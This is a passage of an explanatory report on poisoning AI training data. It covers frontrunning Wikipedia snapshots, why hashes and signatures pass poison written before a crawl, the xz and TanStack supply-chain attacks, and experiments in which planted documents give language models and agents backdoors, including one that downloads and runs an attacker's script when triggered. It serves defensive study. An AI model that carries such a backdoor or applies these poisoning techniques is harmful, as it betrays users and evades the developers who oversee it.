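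*Theia* (2026) describes a project that needed 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident photographs that its curators published as a list of web addresses. The developers wrote a program that retried failed downloads, replaced dead links with others from the list, and rejected incomplete files and error pages saved under image names. These careful checks ensure that the program receives complete images, but they would still accept one that a domain's new owner had substituted for the original.

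### Frontrunning poisoning

With a snapshot, every user gets the same stored copy, so buying a domain later has no effect on it. An attacker can instead try frontrunning poisoning, which means making a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot so that the curator stores the edit before moderators revert it.

Carlini and colleagues studied this attack on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages, so developers use its published snapshots instead. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Its share of today's training data is much smaller. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. But a count of documents can understate Wikipedia's influence, because developers often give it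 extra weight in training (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, *Wikimedia data for AI*, 2024).

Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. The attacker has to know when the snapshot process will copy the article. In 2022, it ran on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, and each copied its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers. The pace hardly varied from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker could estimate the time for article *i* as

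*tᵢ* ≈ *t*₀ + (*sᵢ* − *s*₀)

where *t*₀ is the start of the new snapshot, *s*₀ is the start of the previous one, and *sᵢ* is the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the process reached an article nine hours after it began last time, it would probably do so again.

Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit, but not *sᵢ*. If a snapshot includes an edit from 2:00 and omits one from 6:00, the program must have copied the article between those times. Because each program works through its articles in order, edits to neighboring articles narrow the range further. Carlini and colleagues could determine the time of a past copy to within 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes. They added the two errors and assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy.

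They then estimated how long malicious edits last by searching 18 months of edits for comments that indicated a reversal. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who edits too early gives moderators time to act, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. The expected success rate for an edit made at the predicted time plus an adjustment *a* is

*A*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − *pᵢ*(*a*)) × (1 − *lᵢ*(*a*))

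Here *N* is the number of articles, *pᵢ* is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the program copies article *i*, and *lᵢ* is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of *a*, the result was 0.065, so an attacker who made one such edit to every article would poison about 6.5% of the articles in the snapshot.

This estimate is a calculation, since the researchers didn't edit any articles. Nobody could edit every article, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. The researchers also chose *a* in hindsight. In other respects the estimate is low. It uses the least favorable time within each range of uncertainty and allows only one attempt per article, whereas a real attacker could concentrate on a few articles and try repeatedly. For planting a few hundred documents, an attacker's ability to predict the timing matters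 more than the overall percentage.

Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found higher rates than for English in 22 of them. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also depend more on Wikipedia for these languages.

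### Why hashing the snapshot does not help

A curator can hash a snapshot only after making it, so if an article contains a malicious edit when the curator takes the snapshot, the hash covers that edit too. A moderator may revert the edit ten minutes later, but this corrects only the live article. Every user who downloads the snapshot and checks its hash will confirm that the file is what the curator stored, including the malicious edit. If someone removed the edit from the snapshot, their version would fail the check.

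Comparing the curator's copy with the downloader's copy reveals a split-view attack, because the curator's copy is clean and the downloader's is poisoned. This check misses a frontrunning attack because the two copies are the same. Comparing the article at the time of the snapshot with the article after moderators have reviewed it would help.

### Random ordering and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways for Wikipedia to give its moderators more time to remove malicious edits. The simpler one is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. On English Wikipedia, moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, a malicious edit that lasts 2.5 hours has only about a 10% chance of being copied. The researchers calculate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles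 from an edit made at an arbitrary time. The protection would be weaker if an attacker used many accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

A holding period is more thorough. Wikipedia would hold its snapshot for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in that time, and then release it. Giving moderators a day instead of five minutes to review edits would cut the share of malicious edits they miss from 50% to 10%. Only trusted moderators could make corrections during the holding period, because an attacker could otherwise use it to delete good material or undo repairs.

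Both measures depend on a trusted moderator to distinguish malicious edits from good ones. If nobody does, random ordering won't keep out a lasting malicious edit, and a holding period only delays its release. Attackers can improve their chances by choosing neglected articles or languages with few moderators. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make gradual changes that look valid to a human reader but affect a model trained on them. Their estimates of how long malicious edits last come only from edits that somebody eventually noticed.

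A holding period makes a hash more useful if the curator computes it after the review, because the hash then protects a version that moderators have had a chance to correct. But any poisoned content they missed stays in that version, and the hash check will not detect it.

### Wikipedia's snapshots in 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed how it makes snapshots. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new export system alongside the old ones and to stop the mid-month run, as its engineers recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). *Wikimedia Downloads*, the foundation's public page for these files, recommends the new exports and marks the old ones as deprecated. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the latest snapshot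 longer.

The new system no longer copies articles one after another from the live database. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, it exports them from a separate stored table on the 1st of the month. A full export of English Wikipedia, including old versions of its articles, took about 26 hours in a test. The table receives daily updates, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Check the Wikimedia content history dataset*. The important moment for an attacker is therefore probably the last update before the export, not when the export reaches a particular article.

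The 6.5% estimate therefore does not apply to the new exports, because it depends on the old article-by-article timing. The new exports may be harder or easier to attack. If the last update happens at a predictable hour, an attacker could target that one time for every article instead of estimating a separate time for each. The engineers' plans for the new system mention neither random ordering nor a holding period. The old system also remains in partial use, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator, there is no plan to remove its file of current articles, which is a convenient source for anyone who wants Wikipedia's text without its editing history.

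Wikimedia's engineers decided to replace the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, and each new export now comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains. A user who gets these hashes directly from Wikimedia can detect tampering by other organizations that distribute copies of the snapshots, but the hashes don't protect against frontrunning.

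Users can also get some help judging recent edits themselves. Wikimedia's commercial service gives each new version of an article a score that estimates the risk that it will be reverted, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. A developer could leave out high-risk versions or wait until moderators have dealt with them, much like a private holding period. But Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes such information as context, not a judgment that an edit is good or bad. Wikipedia's moderators can make that judgment, but Carlini and colleagues note that a general web crawl has no trusted curator who can detect malicious edits.

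## Why do the same checks pass poison written before the crawl?

An attacker who frontruns a Wikipedia snapshot has to time the edit carefully, because moderators will soon remove it. Someone who owns a website has no moderators to race. The owner can publish poisoned pages, leave them up for years, and wait for crawlers to collect them. Integrity checks will pass those pages however strong the cryptography is, for the following reason:

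1. An integrity check compares a downloaded copy, *x′*, with a reference computed from an earlier copy, *x*.
2. The check passes if *x′* and *x* are identical.
3. The author wrote the poison before the reference moment, so *x* contains it.
4. If nobody changes the data afterwards, *x′* contains the same poison, and the check passes.

More checks of the same kind don't help, because a later check uses a reference made even later, which also contains the poison. A longer hash or a better signature scheme makes step 2 more reliable but has no effect on step 3. Only a reference from before the poisoning would help, and no such reference can exist for a page that contained the poison in its first version.

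A little probability shows how much a successful check is worth. Suppose the data already contains poison at the reference moment with probability *q*, and that somebody independently poisons it between then and the download with probability *s*. Before any check, the probability that the downloaded copy contains poison is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

A successful hash check rules out later changes, so the probability that the data is poisoned falls to *q*. If *q* is 1% and *s* is 2%, it falls from about 3% to 1%. Repeating the check leaves it at 1%, because clean data and data poisoned before the crawl are equally likely to pass.

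### Web crawls have no trusted original

Carlini and colleagues build this limit into their defense by requiring the curator to take each hash before any attack. This requirement is usually easy to meet for split-view poisoning because the curator's own download can serve as the clean original. They also assume that curators, maintainers and downloaders are honest and that nobody has poisoned the index itself. They accept these assumptions because dataset users already rely on them, which makes the defense quick to adopt.

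"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" states that no trusted "golden" snapshot exists for general web crawls such as Common Crawl. A user can check that a file matches the one Common Crawl stored, but nobody reviewed the billions of pages before they were stored.

If a developer treats last year's crawl as the trusted original and every difference from it as suspect, any poison that attackers had published by then will pass, because that crawl already contains it. Last year's crawl also lacks every page written since, which the developer would have to discard or accept unchecked. The size of a change is not much help either, since Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much an ordinary page may change between versions. They call trusting whole domains instead of individual pages "ad-hoc at best".

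### One poisoned site, every check

Suppose the attacker with several hundred poisoned programming tutorials does everything a careful publisher would do. The attacker registers a domain, gets a certificate for it, signs every page, attaches a signed statement of authorship, and never edits a page after publishing it.

The TLS connection and the curator's hash, signature and log entry all pass verification, as they did for the single tutorial crawled at noon. The attacker's signature on each page passes too. A laboratory downloads the dataset, recomputes its Merkle root and gets the logged value. The laboratory's training platform records that value as an input to the training run, and the laboratory signs the finished model.

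No integrity check in this chain would detect a problem, because the pages have not been altered since the attacker signed them. Nobody has made a false statement, and even the attacker's signature correctly shows that the holder of a certain key approved the pages. The laboratory ends up with an unbroken record from the author to the model, but the model may still have a backdoor. Experiments would be needed to show whether such pages can install one.

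### Other authors with permission to write

An attacker may prefer a site with an established name. Suppose a respected programming site lets its domain expire, and the attacker buys it and replaces the tutorials a month before the curator's first visit. The certificate correctly proves that whoever runs the server currently controls the domain. If the attacker signs the pages, the signature proves only that the new owner approved them.

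The curator's hashes will not expose this attack, although they would if the purchase took place a month after the visit. An archived copy from before the sale would reveal that the pages had changed, and registration records might reveal the sale. Together these would justify a closer look, but they would not establish that the new pages are harmful, because honest buyers also replace a site's old pages.

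Many honest sites let strangers post comments, answers or reviews. The site's server sends the whole page, so TLS covers a comment along with the article above it, and a signature by the site would too. Both prove that the site served the text, but not that its owner read it. If the comment was there when the crawler fetched the page, the curator's hash covers it as well.

The site could require commenters to sign their posts. Signatures would show that two posts came from the same account and would stop an intruder from rewriting someone else's comment, but they would not stop an attacker from opening an account and signing poisoned posts. A developer who accepts only reputable domains is also exposed to this variant, because the comment is posted on a reputable domain.

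A server can recognize many crawlers by the names they announce or by their network addresses, and send them a poisoned page while showing human visitors a harmless one. Carlini and colleagues point out that users of web datasets trust websites to deliver the same content to everyone. TLS can't confirm that a website does this, because it protects each connection separately. A signature on the poisoned version proves that the site approved it, but the site may have signed the harmless version too.

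A curator might detect a server that sends crawlers a different page by fetching the page again from an ordinary home connection, without identifying as a crawler, and comparing the hashes. Different hashes would show that the server had sent two versions, though many honest pages also vary with the visitor's language or the current advertisements. Without the second fetch, the curator's hash would expose the difference if the curator received the harmless text and the downloaders received the poisoned one. But if the curator's crawler received the poison, every later copy will match it. The attacker can also evade the comparison by showing everyone the same poisoned page, at the risk that a human reader notices something odd.

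A malicious dataset author can poison a dataset without needing a website. The author chooses the examples, writes the labels or captions, and then signs the result. The signature proves that the author approved the dataset, and every user's copy will pass the signature check. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

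Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised maintainer could distribute malicious captions. They propose a public log of every address, caption and hash, modeled on the logs that browsers use to monitor certificate authorities. If all users get the same poisoned version, the log entries will agree. The log is then useful because outsiders can examine the captions and report bad ones, which requires someone to judge the content.

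### What a vetted dataset gains from integrity

An integrity check lets an earlier judgment apply to a later copy. If a reviewer was right that *x* is benign, and *x′* is identical to *x*, then *x′* is benign too. Without a hash to confirm the match, the judgment covers only the copy the reviewer examined.

A developer needs both review and integrity checks, as the earlier probabilities show. Suppose a review removes nine-tenths of the poison present at the reference moment, so *q* falls from 1% to 0.1%, while *s* stays at 2%. Without an integrity check, the total risk is still about 2.1%, nearly all of it from later tampering. With the check, it is 0.1%. As review improves, integrity checks can remove a larger share of the remaining risk.

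For this to work, the reviewer must tie the judgment to particular bytes. A statement that "the March dataset is safe" is little help if three files have that name. The SLSA project, whose standard covers records of how software was built, already has a format for this purpose. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that a trusted verifier examines the evidence about a program and publishes its decision as one signed summary, so users don't have to repeat the work. A dataset reviewer could sign a similar summary containing the dataset's hash, the review method and the result.

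The judgment is only as reliable as the review, and it covers only the uses the reviewer considered, since a dataset that was safe for one model may not be safe for another. Hashes are also useful once someone discovers that a file is poisoned, because others can search for its hash and find every exact copy.

### The argument tested on software

Software publishers have signed programs for decades, and attackers have had strong reasons to get malicious programs signed. If the argument is right, malicious code that enters a program before the publisher signs it should pass verification without anyone breaking the cryptography.

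Attackers have occasionally broken the cryptography. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, passed as a Microsoft update because its makers exploited the weakness of MD5. Most signed malware got its signature by simpler means.

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) measured how often Windows malware carried a publisher's signature. Of 153,853 signed files drawn from antivirus reports, 325 were clearly malware, because at least 20 antivirus products had flagged them and few of the labels suggested adware. The signatures on 136 of the 325 were malformed, in most cases apparently because someone had copied them from another program. A proper check rejects such files. The other 189 files were correctly signed, and 109 of those signatures were still valid when the researchers wrote the paper.

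The researchers traced 72 certificates to probable theft or misuse of an honest publisher's key, and 27 to impostors who had persuaded a certificate authority that they represented a real company. They also studied malware that infects software developers' computers and inserts itself into the programs they compile. The developers, unaware of the infection, then sign those programs with their own keys. Starting from 180 developers' machines, variants of this malware could reach 93,016 others. Similarly, a curator can unknowingly hash a poisoned page.

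Those figures exclude the closest counterpart to an attacker who signs his own web page. Kim and colleagues set aside 268,404 programs that carried the signatures of known publishers of "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware. Those publishers typically get their certificates legitimately and sign their own products. The comparison is imperfect because adware is generally less harmful than malware, but this group contains far more files than the one the researchers studied.

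Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. They collected about 3.2 million signed Windows files that antivirus engines had flagged, 1.9 million of which had certificates from public certificate authorities. About 88% of those 1.9 million were unwanted programs and the rest were malware. When an attacker signs a file with a stolen key or a certificate obtained under a false identity, Windows shows the user the same result as for a harmless program. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate after learning of abuse, but they had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malicious files in the collection.

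Both studies show that malicious programs regularly have valid signatures. Neither gives the share of all signed software that is malicious, because both started from files already under suspicion.

### A backdoor signed by a maintainer

The xz backdoor of 2024 is a purer example, because the attacker was an authorized author. xz is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor known as Jia Tan became one of its maintainers, and versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that interfered with ssh, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. xz's original maintainer, Larhzu, states that Jia Tan created and signed the release archives for both versions.

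Anyone who checked those signatures against the public key of Jia Tan, the attacker, would have correctly found that Jia Tan had approved the files. Fedora, a Linux distribution, had stored that key in its xz package as the trusted reference since May 2023, as Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list after the discovery.

Comparing the release archives with the public repository could have revealed the backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test files, but the line that activated it appeared only in the archives. Larhzu confirms that the files in the repository are harmless without that line. However, a difference alone was not alarming, because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks. The comparison would also have missed the backdoor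 if Jia Tan had put the line in both places.

### Malicious packages with accurate build records

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript projects, within six minutes. The malware collected passwords and access keys from developers' machines (InfoQ, 2026). Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes these packages as the first malicious ones on npm, the main JavaScript registry, to carry valid SLSA provenance.

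The attackers did not forge that provenance. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured automatic job ran code from the proposal with the project's own permissions. This code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that different jobs share. When TanStack's official release job next ran, it loaded the planted files, which read a temporary credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The resulting records named the correct repository, release job and branch.

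The package would have passed a user's check that it came from the expected build system. SLSA concludes that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one."

According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Build Level 2, although several reports stated that the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from interfering with one another and from accessing signing credentials. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack. The TanStack case is therefore partly a failure of integrity protection, because outsiders tampered with a legitimate project's build before the platform signed the result.

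SLSA Level 3 would not stop someone in Jia Tan's position. It guarantees that the platform built the package faithfully from the source code, but SLSA explicitly does not ensure that the source code was written with good intentions. A maintainer who writes a backdoor into the source would still get a fully accurate Level 3 record.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Signatures have the same limit in both fields, but software engineers have better ways to make up for it. They can run a suspicious program and watch what it does.

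Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the xz backdoor because ssh logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that looks for memory errors was reporting faults. He recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the recordings diverged, and followed the code from there. The backdoor's maker had tried to prevent this by making it avoid some debugging tools and stay inactive unless several conditions held, such as the program having started under the right name. But the backdoor slowed ordinary logins while it searched for the functions it would replace, so Freund did not need to know the conditions in advance.

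The TanStack packages lasted even less time. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes. The release jobs that published them had also failed, because the project's own tests caught a problem after the malware had run. SLSA notes that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have pointed to the attack within minutes.

A training document does nothing that an engineer can watch in this way. The engineer could run the login routine from one of the poisoned tutorials and find that it accepts any password, but poison written in ordinary sentences can't be run. Its effect appears only after someone trains a model on it with the rest of the data. Even then, the engineer may see nothing unusual without the trigger.

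Software engineers can also have someone else compile the same source code on separate machines. If the original build was compromised, the two results will differ. SLSA recommends such independent rebuilds as a complement to provenance. This would work against the xz releases, because a build from the public repository would lack the line that activated the backdoor. It does not work against poisoned data, because the poison is in the source material. A second crawl would collect the same pages from the same owner, and a second laboratory that trained on them could reproduce the backdoor.

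## How practical is it to poison a model with pages written before the crawl?

The attacker's programming tutorials pass every integrity check, but they do harm only if they reach a model's training data, there are enough of them to teach the backdoor, and the backdoor survives later training. Researchers have measured each step, but with different kinds of poison, and none of the main experiments followed poison from a live website to a finished model.

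### Reaching the training data

A web page becomes training data only after a crawler copies it, software extracts its text, and filters accept it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimate how often a poisoned comment on someone else's website would make it through these steps. Without posting anything on a live site, they took pages that Common Crawl had collected in December 2025, replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones about 38 words long, and processed the pages with the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

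They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% also passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page adds a poisoned document to the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 / 0.00134). Most of those attempts would be wasted on pages without comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), which is a small job for automated posting software.

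The filters reject most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving about 5.5% overall. An attacker who posted only on English pages would lose far fewer. Pages with their original comments did only somewhat better, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to help them pass, but survival did not improve significantly. Because the filters score whole pages, an attacker's choice of page probably matters more than the wording of the comment.

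The estimate may make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% includes many pages that display comments but don't accept them from strangers. In a separate sample in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the same share held for the main sample, an attacker choosing pages at random would need roughly 820,000 attempts. Some servers also block automated posting, and a moderator may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. The estimate also leaves out the attacker's uncertainty about which pages the next crawl will include, because the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

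These rates need not hold for pages the attacker owns. The attacker needs nobody's permission to write there and can put the poison in the main text, which extraction software is designed to keep. The attacker can also test a draft against the published filters before posting it. But a crawler may never visit a new website, although buying an expired domain that crawlers have visited before could help. A developer who discovers one bad page can also block the whole domain, which is not an option when the poison is in comments on thousands of legitimate sites.

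Website owners' pages do pass such filters in large numbers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web text, for pages from news outlets that governments own, fund or control, and found 118 million. They counted only pages that had passed the filters, so their figures don't show what share of such pages pass.

A site can stay out of the data altogether if scripts load its content, because Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text ads, because scripts load the ads. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, found the same problem with Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that redistributes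 state media under other names. Common Crawl had indexed many Glassbridge sites, but the pages that DFRLab checked were empty shells.

### How many documents it takes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a great deal of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and larger models received more clean text.

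The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not work. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

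The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, as earlier work assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model no evidence against the backdoor. Accurate pages about a well-known subject do give the model evidence against a false claim about that subject, so the finding that a fixed number is enough may not extend to propaganda.

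Souly and colleagues ran a second test on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

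They did not test whether this kind of backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents can teach a more complex behavior. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They also put the documents straight into the training data, where no filter could reject them. A quality filter can easily catch long runs of random text, and Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text removes nearly all such runs.

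The figure of 186,000 attempts combines results from two experiments that used texts of different lengths. The 250 documents that installed the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the comments in the survival test were about 38 words long. Neither experiment shows that 250 comments of that length could install a backdoor.

### Surviving the later training

Developers usually collect or write the data for later training stages themselves, so an attacker on the web cannot easily reach it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison from the first stage of training lasts through clean later stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing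 commands on a computer. This training had three stages: imitating example answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and practicing tasks whose results a program can check.

The planted behavior was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. This is far more dangerous than producing gibberish, because the attacker can later change the script without altering the model again.

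Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request might supply. They gave each model 32 tries at every request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. The table shows this success rate for the finished agents beside the single-try rate, averaged over three training runs.

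| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try rate is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, while the single-try rate is closer to one user's risk on a single occasion. With the ordinary trigger, even the single-try rate is alarming for the largest model. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so the tests would not have raised suspicion.

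The gap between the two triggers has more than one possible cause. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software or equipment, where downloading and running a script was a natural response. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloading or installing something. The command almost never appeared when they removed the rare string, but they report no matching test of setup requests with a different path. It is therefore unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request.

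This attack also used much more poison than the gibberish experiment. The 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, on thousands of topics and in many styles. In five further runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command. These documents were short, so a fairer comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250 is 2,500, which contain a similar amount of text. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. Two smaller agents with the ordinary trigger never responded to it.

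An amount of poison that reliably teaches a model to produce gibberish is therefore far too little to plant a dependable malicious command that survives later training. Hu and colleagues leave open whether this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. Using 50,000 documents and the rare string, they got 20.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and results can vary widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger at 0.1%, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

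An attacker's costs depend heavily on whether poisoning takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. FineWeb contains more than 15 trillion tokens of English text, so poisoning 0.1% of it would take some 75 million documents of about 200 tokens each. If half a million documents are enough whatever the size of the dataset, a well-funded organization could write them with a language model, although getting them all crawled would still be difficult.

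### Why larger models kept more poison in one experiment and less in another

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack succeeded more often as models grew. Graf and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. They wrote short question-and-answer passages favoring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 passages, repeated many times, into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This poison had no trigger. They then measured, on 20 new questions, how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring the chosen company.

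With poison at 0.1% of the text, the raw 1.3-billion-parameter model favored the company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, cut the difference to 2.6 points. The effect shrank less in the smallest model, from 18.6 points to 7.4. Passages without labels marking the question and the answer are harder to filter out, but they had no effect on the largest model.

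One probable reason for the disagreement is that instruction tuning covers the behavior that Graf and colleagues planted. It teaches a model to answer ordinary questions, such as one about two car makers. The agents' later training probably contained few if any examples of the trigger followed by a correct response, so little or nothing in it contradicted the backdoor.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger phrase turned the refusals off. Clean preference training on examples about harmlessness, the behavior the backdoor had changed, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues also used safety examples in their preference training, but these had little to do with typing commands, and the success rate hardly changed.

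The form of the poison matters too. The documents that produced the 92.7% success rate state a rule in ordinary prose, as though describing how some system works. When Hu and colleagues planted sample conversations instead, the success rate for the same model and trigger fell to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief it can apply in new situations, whereas a sample conversation teaches a pattern of response that later training overwrites. Graf and colleagues' passages were closer to sample conversations, and there were only 40 for each pair of companies.

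The two teams may disagree because the sizes of the models they tested barely overlap. They also measured different things, and counting any success in 32 tries makes a rare behavior look common, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, because the single-try rate rose with model size too. Earlier work doesn't settle the matter. Souly and colleagues cite one experiment in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They cite another in which backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted those backdoors after the initial training.

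The results don't settle whether the poisoned tutorials would work. Later training is unlikely to correct the broken login routine, because it appears only when a user mentions one obscure project. But several hundred tutorials may be too few, because the model would have to write a flawed routine that fits each user's program rather than repeat a fixed command. Hu and colleagues list this kind of attack among those they have not tested.

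### Real campaigns and search-backed answers

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. A false page can change the answer without being in the training data, and the operator can undo the damage by blocking the site. Reports about real campaigns often fail to distinguish this from training-data poisoning.

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites and found that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators believe it mainly targets AI models rather than human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

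In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard described the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", meaning the pages that a chatbot finds by searching. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) instead attributes the repeated claims to training.

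Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those disputed the claim or called it unverified. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to flag it as disinformation.

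Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, and find little support for grooming. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can deliberately publish on a topic that nobody else covers. The audit is small, and the chatbots it tested are now well out of date.

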